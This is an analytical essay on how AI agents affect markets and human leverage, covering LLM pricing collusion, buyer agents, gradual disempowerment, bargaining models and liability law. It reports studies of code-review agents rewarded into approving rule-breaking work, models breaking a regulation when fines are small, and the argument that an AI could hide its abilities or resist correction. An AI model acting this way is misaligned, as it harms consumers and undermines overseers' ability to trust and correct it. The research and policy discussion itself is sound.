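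### What makes collusion fragile

Keppo and colleagues are more hopeful. They ran two copies of an open DeepSeek model against each other, and prices settled 22% above the competitive level. Telling one agent to consider only the current round's profit reduced that gap to 10%, and hiding the rival's past prices from one agent instead reduced it to 7%. Both results fit what happened at the petrol stations, since the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent that ignores future profit, and an agent can't retaliate against price cuts it can't see. Replacing one of the agents with a model less than half the size made almost no difference, leaving prices 21% above the competitive level.

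Real markets may not contain the differences that helped. An owner has no reason to tell an agent to ignore future profits, and online shops publish their prices. Agents often come from different suppliers, but in Lee's markets this gave buyers little dependable protection. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that agents from different companies colluded about as much as agents from the same one.

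Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Their percentages overstate the effect because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price should fall as sellers are added. Calculations for the same market by Lee and Park and by Lee put it at 1.37 for three sellers and 1.33 for four, and the same formula gives about 1.31 for five.

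| Sellers | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the competitive price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

In the corrected figures, four sellers overcharged by about as much as two sellers did, and three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the cheapest was about 15% too expensive at the end.

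How a seller sets up its agent may matter more than any of this. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tried ended up near the competitive price, but language models that read their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Language models that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, from a summary of past results, gradually lowered their prices towards cost when they faced each other. Revising less often is also much cheaper to run, so sellers of low-value goods may choose it to save money, whether or not they care about fairness.

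A newcomer disrupts collusion between Q-learning sellers, because each seller has learned to deal with one particular rival. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether the same is true of language models, using pairs of agents that check each other's code instead of setting prices. A reward had taught both agents to approve work that their rules told them to reject. When Cahyono replaced one of them, the newcomer followed the rules at first, but as long as the reward continued, the pair usually went back to approving everything. With two of the three models tested, this happened faster than it did with two fresh agents. Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but it gave no usable answer because fresh agents didn't start out competing.

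### High prices with no collusion at all

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when sellers look after their own interests and don't threaten to punish undercutting, contrary to what economists have usually assumed.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to 100 for it, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The first seller installs software that learns which single price would have earned the most so far. The second ignores its rival and randomly charges 100 on 60% of days and 50 on the rest.

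The first seller's software soon settles on a price of 99. At that price, the seller makes the sale on 60% of days and earns 59.40 a day on average. Charging 49 would win the sale every day but earn only 49. The second seller makes its sales on the days it charges 50, and earns 20 a day on average. Buyers pay an average of 79.40 for something that would be almost free in a price war. Nobody has made a threat, and both sellers earn far more than they would in a price war.

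The proof covers a broad family of learning software and almost any rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Numerical results in the paper suggest that prices in such markets stay above roughly 74% of the monopoly level. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that high prices can't last if both sellers pass a stricter test, which checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging a different price on the days it chose a given one. The second seller here would fail because it sold nothing on the days it charged 100 and could have sold at 98.

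All of these harms are limited. Sellers gain nothing by charging more than the monopoly price, and they still have to offer something people want to buy. Collusion moves money from buyers to owners and leaves some people without goods they would have bought at a fair price. That is a real loss, but far short of divergence. Cowen also expects agents' collusion to break down from time to time, so that some prices climb for a while and then suddenly drop.

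### Agents on the buyer's side

Buyers can have agents too. In the notes that Cowen published, Collison calls companies "in some sense the original superintelligence", because they can put far more thought into a sale than a distracted customer. One of his examples is the insurance offered at the end of a booking, which typically costs much more than an ordinary policy. An agent that never gets tired would turn it down and look for every coupon.

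Loyal agents might help with prices that shoppers can't compare. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one shop in Washington, shoppers saw four different prices for a dozen eggs ($3.99, $4.28, $4.59 and $4.79). Each shopper saw only one price, but the seller could see all four, and so could a company whose agents shopped for millions of people. Instacart said its price tests were limited and random, and ended them within two weeks of the report.

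Some of the savings would come from other customers. Collison points out that people who forget to cancel subscriptions subsidise those who remember. Suppose a streaming service costs 1,000 a month to run and has 100 subscribers paying 10 each, 20 of whom never watch it. If their agents cancel, the service has to charge the other 80 people 12.50 each. The 20 save 200 between them and the 80 pay 200 more. The 80 are worse off because the 20 agents did what they should, though few people would call that unjust.

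Buyers who compare every price may do little to prevent tacit collusion, even though they would reward any seller that cut its price. In the petrol station example, if drivers' agents compared every price, a station that undercut its rival might earn 340 on the first day instead of 250, but the price war that followed might leave each station with 20 a day instead of 100. The larger gain and the larger loss nearly cancel out. The high price would last if each day counted for at least 50% as much as the one before, compared with 47% originally.

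### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which agents represented everyone. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without further human input. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for things such as a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Of the employees surveyed, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

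Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, only for comparison. In two of the four versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large compared with the median price of $12. One buyer bought the same broken bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

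Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference, but the choice of model did. People with the worse model, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance.

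These were volunteers trading spare belongings with colleagues, so strangers with more at stake might be more attentive. The price gaps still tell us about the second route, because on any one item, whatever a better agent gains for its owner comes from the person on the other side. If everyone upgraded, most of the advantage would disappear, since the two effects combined would raise prices by only about 23 cents. Suppose the better model cost each side an extra $1 per deal. Each person would have a good reason to pay it, but once both had, they would have spent $2 between them to move the price by about 23 cents. The upgrade could still be worthwhile if better agents found trades that weaker ones missed. People with Opus did complete about two more deals each, though some of those may have been deals that people with Haiku would otherwise have made.

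### How accurate advice can make a shopper worse off

An agent that knows its owner's tastes perfectly can still leave her with a worse purchase. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows how, using a model of a shopping platform that carries two of three competing products. Without AI, shoppers see only those two. An AI assistant looks at all three and shows each shopper the two that are best for her, and she chooses between them. The sellers know this and adjust their prices.

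The trouble arises because people give too little weight to quality when price stands out in a comparison. For example, a shopper might count only half of any difference in quality.

| Product | What it is worth to her | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 56 |
| B | 80 | Not shown | 42 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 30 |

Without AI, she compares A with C. A is better by 60, which feels like 30 to her, and costs 25 more, so she buys A and comes out 40 ahead. With the assistant, she sees A and B, which are her two best options, with A correctly ranked first and cheaper than before. A is better than B by 20, which feels like 10, and costs 14 more, so she buys B and comes out 38 ahead. That is 2 less than without AI, although buying A would have left her 44 ahead.

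In Guo and colleagues' model, shoppers as a whole still gain when this happens. An assistant that understood the shopper's habit could also prevent the mistake by showing her A next to C. An agent that bought the best product for her would avoid the mistake too, but sellers would then change their prices, sometimes raising them. When shoppers stop underrating quality, the maker of the best product has less need to keep its price down.

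The platform chooses which kind of AI to offer, and it earns commission only on the products it carries. Guo and colleagues find that it generally prefers to carry the two better products and offer an agent that makes the choice for the shopper. This can help or hurt shoppers, and in some cases both they and the platform would have been better off without the AI. The result comes from a theoretical model with three products and an assistant that knows exactly what every shopper wants. It is useful because the losses appear even though nobody has paid the assistant to favour any product.

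### Who pays for the agent

Real agents may take fees from sellers, as Muse will. Manchon contrasts shopping through an agent with searching on Amazon, where small type marks the sponsored results and the shopper can scroll past them. An agent returns a short list and a sentence of explanation. The shopper can't see which products it left out or whether a payment helped the others onto the list.

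The sellers don't need to pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, and their tactics reinforce one another without any agreement.

People who have no agent can also end up paying agents' fees. Suppose agents bring in 40% of a shop's sales and their makers charge the shop 5% of each of those sales. The fees come to 2% of the shop's revenue. If the shop charges everyone the same price and passes the fees on, all its customers pay about 2% more, including those who did their own shopping.

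A subscription like the one for Dots avoids this because the shopper pays for the agent. But people who can't afford a subscription may end up with weaker agents or ones that sellers pay for. If Project Deal is a fair guide, many of them won't realise what this costs them.

Supplying agents to both sides would put a company in an even stronger position. Manchon points to Uber, whose software sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. Each sees only their own number, so neither can tell how the other was treated. Researchers at Oxford studied more than 1.5 million trips in Britain and found that after Uber changed its pricing algorithm in 2023, passengers paid more, drivers earned less per hour, and Uber's share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it didn't recognise the figures.

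Shoppers' best protection may be the freedom to use an agent that the store doesn't supply, and the courts haven't settled whether they have it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can shop on Amazon for its user, arguing that the agent entered the store without permission while disguised as an ordinary browser. A judge blocked Comet, but in August 2026 an appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that the user is the one visiting the store because the agent acts only when told to. The lawsuit continues. If Amazon wins, stores could turn away agents they haven't approved, and more shoppers would have to rely on one supplied by the company selling to them.

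## Whether people would keep leverage over an economy run by AI agents

Amazon has to care which agents shoppers prefer because it wants the shoppers' money. If people lost this kind of leverage, a divergence between agents' goals and human welfare would be far more serious, because people could no longer reverse it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people have more leverage than they notice. They use some of it deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott, but most of it comes from institutions' need for them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for work. Strangers grow and ship your coffee because you have money, and you have money mainly because somebody needs your work. If AI did the work, the money might go elsewhere. People could then lose their influence even if no AI system seized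 power and each one did its task as instructed.

### Workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences

Firms have reasons to replace workers with AI besides its speed and price. Employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, and few equivalents apply to AI. Automation also speeds up when people expect it. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting won't train as an accountant, which leaves firms with fewer accountants to hire.

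Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now, but their share of total spending shrinks until nearly all economic activity serves AI operations that matter to no one. In absolute disempowerment, automated firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and housing become unaffordable even if entertainment is almost free.

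Governments also rely on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live off oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens. This is some of the best evidence that people lose leverage when a government needs them less, because it has already happened. But even those states need people to staff their armies, a check that automated security forces would remove.

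The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has tended to die out with them, whereas AI systems could keep passing it on. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and people did much of the spreading.

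### How one loss could lead to another

If people lost their wages, a government could tax automated firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden onto the state. The government would need its citizens' taxes less, even as they came to rely on it for the money they live on.

Firms can also use their wealth to change the rules. The tobacco industry spent decades shaping law and public attitudes. Automated firms could do the same to get rules that favour more automation, which would make them even richer.

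These links can also work in people's favour. Voters who still control the state can protect their incomes, and people with incomes are harder for a state to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues show how losses could spread, but they don't show that this effect would be stronger than the protective one.

### Would people notice and respond?

Tom Davidson guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over events. Finally, he asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerged, since a gradual decline leaves more time to act than a coup does.

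Other critics ask, as Christiano did about Critch's story, how owners would lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders already know little about what their companies do day to day, and they still receive dividends. If voters were going hungry while firms built data centres, a politician could presumably win an election by promising them food.

Supporters of the argument answer that people can lose control of something they still formally own. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide how to spend the money. British kings did notice they were losing power, though, and Charles I was executed after fighting a war over it. The comparison therefore suggests that people would resist losing control, but it gives less reason to expect them to succeed.

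*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters could interrupt it by limiting what AI may do. Kulveit and colleagues support some limits but expect them mostly to delay people's loss of power. Limits cost money, so countries that reject them may grow faster, and the strongest economies could be the ones where people have the least say.

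### A bargain in which people matter less

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks how much leverage people would need to stay at least as well off as they were before AI. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the result depends on the following quantities:

- *x* is the share of resources that people get.
- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people.
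- γ is the cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's full output.
- α is the AI's alignment, meaning the weight it puts on people's welfare rather than its own goal.
- *x̄* is the share people need to keep supplying labour and infrastructure.
- *x*ₕ is the share people need to live as well as they did before AI.

The first case is an AI that does not care about people and has nothing to fear from them, so α and γ are both 0. It could produce 100 with all the resources and people's help, but only 50 without people, so θ is 0.5. If it gives people a share *x*, it keeps the rest and produces 100 × (1 − *x*). It gains from the deal only if that exceeds 50, so it will give up less than half.

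In Mohseni's main example, AI makes resources three times as productive in people's hands, so people need a third of them to live as well as before. They need only 5% to keep working. Any share between 33% and 50% therefore leaves both sides better off. In general, such a share exists only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ)

With these numbers, θ has to be below two-thirds.

| AI's independence (θ) | Output without people | Upper limit on the share it would give | Enough to give people the third they need? |
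|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 80% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20% | No |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0% | No |

The AI's raw capability doesn't matter here. If it could produce 1,000 with people and 500 without them, it would still give up less than half of the 1,000.

Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. Their leverage depends on how well they would live if bargaining failed, and that could be worse than life before AI. If a breakdown would halve their welfare and the AI has all the bargaining power, both sides would agree, without violence, to a deal that gives people about 13% of the resources and leaves them living half as well as they used to, even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

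For a while, people can get leverage from threats instead of from being useful. If the AI is fully independent, people keep their old standard of living only if γ is greater than *x*ₕ, which means they must be able to destroy more than a third of what it could produce. Suppose they can destroy 50 units by cutting off electricity. That is half the output of an AI that can make 100 units, but only 5% of the output of one that can make 1,000.

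When people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on α. If *κ* is the AI's capability and *b* is people's welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the model's units, a fully independent AI leaves people better off only if

α > *κx*ₕ / (*κx*ₕ + *b*)

That is about 0.35 when *κ* is 1, 0.84 when it is 10, and 0.98 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but they approach 1 (perfect alignment) as capability grows.

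This last result holds only if the AI's goal makes extra resources increasingly valuable as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's settings. With such goals, about 42% of the combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more, but none did when the value of extra resources didn't grow with capability. Mohseni also assumes that θ rises as AI improves. New kinds of work for people could keep θ down, and nobody has measured it.

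Mohseni's results also make it less certain that people will respond in time. An AI can't credibly promise to keep sharing once it no longer has to, so people may halt its development even when both sides could gain from continuing. And if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is aligned, so people might never get the warning they were waiting for.

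### What competition among AI systems adds

Competition between AI systems helps people as long as the systems need their help. If several systems bid for that help, each keeps raising its offer until winning is worth no more than working alone. This leaves people with a share of 1 − θ, which is half when θ is 0.5. When θ is 0.8, they get only 20%, less than the third they need. When θ is 1, people's help adds nothing, so no system bids for it. Rival agents that are copies of one model might not bid against each other.

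People also compete with one another. If several identical groups can each supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Technicians who jointly controlled a power grid could hold out for a good share, but not if they bargained separately.

Selection makes the problem worse if agents that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned agents leave a third of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. The selfish agents will spread faster unless punishment takes at least a third of their resources on average. Inspectors who catch half of them and confiscate half of what they have take only a quarter on average, which is too little to stop them. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, how much agents served people depended on how well people could direct rewards to the agents that served them.

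### Whether people could stay worth hiring

Many economists would question whether θ ever gets close to 1. The economics writer Noah Smith accepts in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, republished 2026) that AI may become better than people at everything. He thinks people could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage, the principle that it is most efficient to give each task to whoever gives up the least by doing it.

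Suppose one unit of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work in an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor does the medical work, they produce $2,200. If the AI does the medical work instead, they produce less than $1,200, because the doctor's next-best job is worth less than $200. So the doctor keeps her job, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

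This works because computing power is scarce. If firms could make as much as they wanted for $150 a unit, they could use it for both medicine and engineering. A clinic would then pay the doctor at most $30 an hour, because a fifth of a unit could do the same work. Smith replies that a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so its price would stay high. That requires demand to grow faster than supply, which he thinks might happen because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling every four years.

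People's leverage also depends on which resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers and paying them in energy or medicine, because people don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people use up what the AI needs, and it does better by taking the energy for itself. Smith makes the same exception and now favours some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. He compares people to horses, which were displaced partly because the city land they occupied had become more valuable for other uses.

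Comparative advantage doesn't settle how many jobs there would be or what they would pay. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that the theory would hold even if people were left with a few tasks at a fraction of today's wages. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage shows that θ is below 1. For people to live as well as before, θ has to be below 1 − *x*ₕ, a much stronger condition.

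### Living on capital or trading with AI

People who own enough don't need jobs, as long as the law protects their property as Hanson expects. They would depend on that law more than workers do today, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, only another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself could enforce their property rights. In either case, people's safety would again depend on alignment.

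Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems that don't share human goals a reason to keep the peace. In their model, a side that attacks first gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, each side would gain 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each would have gained more than it could by attacking.

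That calculation gives the last trade the same weight as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades before peace was worth more than attacking. But if each trade counts 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300, which is less than the value of attacking. Larger gains from each trade would favor peace, and so would the prospect of a more destructive war, since even a likely winner may prefer to bargain if fighting would destroy much of what it wanted. War remains possible in their model even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack too.

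Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every right that people have. Rights to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their workings private, could let AI systems quickly become powerful enough that they no longer need peace with people. Salib and Goldstein also accept that their proposal stops working if people have nothing left to offer. Rights to trade could therefore help while people and AI systems depend on each other, but they couldn't prolong that dependence indefinitely.

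### An AI with no use for people

An AI that doesn't need people might also have little reason to hurt them. Mohseni attributes this argument to Barnett (2024) and partly accepts it. If the AI can achieve all its goals without interfering with what people own, people lose nothing when it stops dealing with them.

Economic growth strengthens the point. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in people's hands, instead of three times, people could live as well as before on 1% of those resources. An AI with limited goals would have little reason to take that 1%, but one that could always use more would gain by taking it. It might not need violence, because it could outbid people for land and energy. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for AI with limited goals but weak for AI with unlimited ones.

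People may also want the power to correct AI, and an AI gives up more by granting them that power than by providing them with goods. The more likely people are to use that power to change the AI's goal, the more the AI has to care about them before it will accept correction.

### The few who own the agents

People as a group could keep their leverage while most individuals lost theirs. If agents stay loyal, the other party in Mohseni's bargain is their owners, and how everyone else fares depends on how well the owners could live without them and how much the owners care about them. Davidson thinks extreme concentration of power is much more likely than everyone gradually losing influence, and Smith worries that a few owners of AI could become enormously rich while most workers get a small raise.

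Mohseni calculated what would happen if 5% of the population controlled something AI needed, such as chips. Even with no alignment, that group stayed better off than before AI until the AI could produce 92% of its full output alone. Everyone else needed an alignment of 0.81 to stay better off when the AI could produce only half its full output alone.

The difference comes from assuming that the majority have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. If both groups were in the same position, the majority would need no alignment at that point either. The assumption is plausible because an employer can replace a worker more easily than it can replace the only supplier of chips. Average welfare could then rise while most people became worse off. People with no shares and no job would have to rely on their votes, while their government got most of its money from the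 owners.

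## Laws and charges that make owners answer for their agents

Voting protects people without shares or jobs only if governments pass rules that change what AI agents do. Most current proposals would do this by making an agent's owner or developer pay costs that would otherwise fall on someone else.

| Measure | Problem it mainly addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits under general liability law | Agents that harm outsiders, whether or not they are loyal | In force, but few rulings on agents |
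| US bills on liability for AI agents | Agents that harm outsiders | Proposed |
| Duty of loyalty to shoppers | Agents that don't serve their owners | Proposed by scholars |
| Agents built to obey the law | Loyal agents that break the law for their owners | Proposed by scholars |
| Limits on shared pricing software | Loyal agents that keep prices high together | In force in California and New York |
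| Charge on AI capacity | Agents that divert their owners' resources | Theory |

### Who pays when an agent harms someone

A firm that must pay for the harm it does has the same incentive as one facing the charge of 5 on each dirty unit, so it keeps the clean process. Liability also gives owners a reason to avoid disobedient agents, and it slows the spread of harmful agents by reducing the profit available to pay for more of them.

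Whether the developer or the owner is liable affects which precautions get taken. Suppose each job an agent does has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 of damage to a stranger, an expected harm of 20. The developer could halve the risk by spending 3 a job on better training, and the owner could halve it by spending 8 a job on supervision. A liable developer would spend 3 to save 10. A liable owner who can't tell a well-trained agent from a badly trained one would spend 8 to save 10, and the cheaper precaution would go unused. But if only developers were liable, owners would have little reason to give careful instructions.

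US law hasn't settled who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer has to be, and there are few precedents on either question. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, while legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough.

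Some members of Congress want to settle liability for agents by statute. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, so their supporters may have to reintroduce them.

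Employers often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work, and several legal scholars want to treat the owners of AI agents the same way. The analogy is weakest when an agent disobeys. Kolt cites the objection that a person isn't responsible for what an agent does beyond the authority it has, or appears to have. An owner could then escape liability by showing that the agent had ignored instructions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about a founder who staffs a company entirely with agents and doesn't supervise them.

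In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the summaries, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The case was about published text, but the same reasoning would make it harder for a company to blame its agent for a bad purchase or a break-in.

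European Union countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The software's maker must pay if a defect injures someone or damages their property, even if the maker was careful. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as overpaying. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

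The main objection to liability without proof of carelessness is that it can keep useful agents off the market. A developer that must pay for all the harm an agent does, but can charge for only part of the benefit, will sometimes withhold an agent that would do more good than harm. Supporters reply that without liability, people who never chose to use the agent bear the harm from its mistakes.

### Owners who can't pay

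A court can't collect damages from an owner who doesn't have the money to pay them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons not to rely on lawsuits alone, along with the difficulty of detecting what an agent did and proving that it caused the harm.

Suppose a firm with assets of 100 runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000 of damage. The expected harm is 10, but the firm can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is 1. A precaution that costs 4 and removes the risk would leave society 6 better off but the firm 3 worse off, so the firm skips it. A rival with assets of 1,000 would take the precaution and have higher costs. Liability can therefore favor the firms least able to pay for the damage they cause, and a rich company could get the same advantage by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

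Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge the small firm at least 10 a year, but much less if the insurer could verify that the firm had taken the precaution. The law could also make developers pay when owners can't. Neither remedy is much use if nobody can trace the agent to a developer or an owner, which is one reason for proposals to give agents registered identities.

### A duty of loyalty to the shopper

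Compensating third parties for harm does not help a shopper whose own agent works against her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent whose platform tells it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The shopper gets what she asked for within her price limit, so the agent seems helpful and she doesn't notice the harm. The paper also cites a published specification for AI models that ranks the platform's instructions above the user's.

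Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents owe their clients loyalty, and clients can often recover a secret commission. Suppose a kettle costs $30 from one seller and $34 from another, which pays a $2 fee to the platform running the shopper's AI agent. If the agent picks the more expensive kettle, a duty of loyalty could require the platform to refund the shopper the $4 difference and give up its $2 fee. A shopper is unlikely to sue over $4, but a regulator might act if it happened to a million shoppers.

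This duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI systems can't be agents under the common law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using agency law to identify the harms designers should prevent, rather than applying it directly. Consumer law already covers part of the problem. Since April 2025, for example, Britain's competition regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

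A duty of loyalty would cost platforms some of the fees that now let them offer agents for free. Platforms might get round it by asking shoppers to accept biased rankings in terms that few people read, so the law would have to specify which protections shoppers can't sign away. Charging every seller the same fee would remove the reason to favour one over another, though the platform would still gain from every purchase. Even perfect loyalty to shoppers wouldn't prevent harm to other people, such as those in the town downstream whose water is polluted.

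### Agents that obey the law before their owner

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be loyal only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their owners whenever they expect to get away with it. A henchman still obeys many laws, because getting caught would hurt its owner. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some owners to want henchmen. If those owners make more money as a result, selection will favour henchmen too.

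The proposal would give agents legal duties without giving them rights, and the law could also put duties on the people who develop, possess, deploy or use them. A court might treat supplying a henchman, an agent that will break the law for its user, as negligent in itself, so a victim wouldn't need to show what had gone wrong in the agent's training. In the riskiest settings, an agent would have to pass a test before anyone could deploy it. Contract law also offers a remedy that doesn't involve a fine, because it often lets people cancel a deal they made because of a lie. For example, a supplier that cut its soda price after an agent invented a cheaper offer could cancel the deal.

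This approach avoids some of the trouble with building "what society wants" into an agent. People disagree about the law too, but they mostly agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about its meaning. But the law has gaps, and a law-following agent will still use the dirty process if it is legal.

Testing every private agent before release could also slow innovation and restrict people's freedom. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this. They argue most strongly for testing agents that do government work, where legal immunities often block lawsuits, and are unsure whether to require it of private firms. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably they follow them.

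### What current models do with a legal rule

Today's agents don't reliably follow the law. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol told twelve models to buy toner for a company and keep costs down. The models' instructions included an environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

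When the regulation plainly required a certified supplier and the instructions didn't mention a penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then told the models that breaking the rule carried a $2,400 fine and that an audit was unlikely. Compliance fell in seven models, most sharply in Gemini 3 Flash, where it dropped from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. Across all combinations of wording and penalty, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best.

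| Model | Complied, no penalty mentioned | Complied, small fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Some models seem to have treated the small fine as a price that was lower than the cost of complying. That is a good response to a charge that matches the harm, but a bad one to a ban backed by a token fine. An unscrupulous owner could also get her agent to break the law without ordering it to, by telling it how small the fine is.

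Time pressure reduced compliance more. With a softly worded rule, a small fine and an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Telling the models to obey all laws, whatever the user wanted, brought Qwen 3.5 back to 100%, but no other model got above 45%.

However, the agents seldom hid their violations. In 96% of violations their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so an inspector with access to the records would often find the evidence. News that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% in one condition. Okamoto and colleagues tested mostly cheaper, openly available models, with 25 attempts per condition, so their results are weaker evidence about the most capable agents. But *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on ordinary requests that they could carry out illegally, found that larger models weren't more lawful. Giving the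 models the text of the relevant law helped but didn't guarantee compliance.

### Price-fixing without an agreement

US competition law does not cover tacit collusion because the sellers never make an agreement. A judge would also struggle to write an order against it, since no seller can ignore its rivals' prices.

Prosecutors have more grounds for a case when competitors share software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, accusing it of using the landlords' private data to keep rents high. In similar cases, courts have disagreed about whether such arrangements are always illegal or must be judged by their effects. Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted New York and California* notes that evidence on whether the software used competitors' information has been important. RealPage's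 settlement with Nevada lets it keep developing the software but limits its use of private data, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *State Legislation Increasingly Targets Pricing Technologies*. The Justice Department proposed a similar settlement in November 2025.

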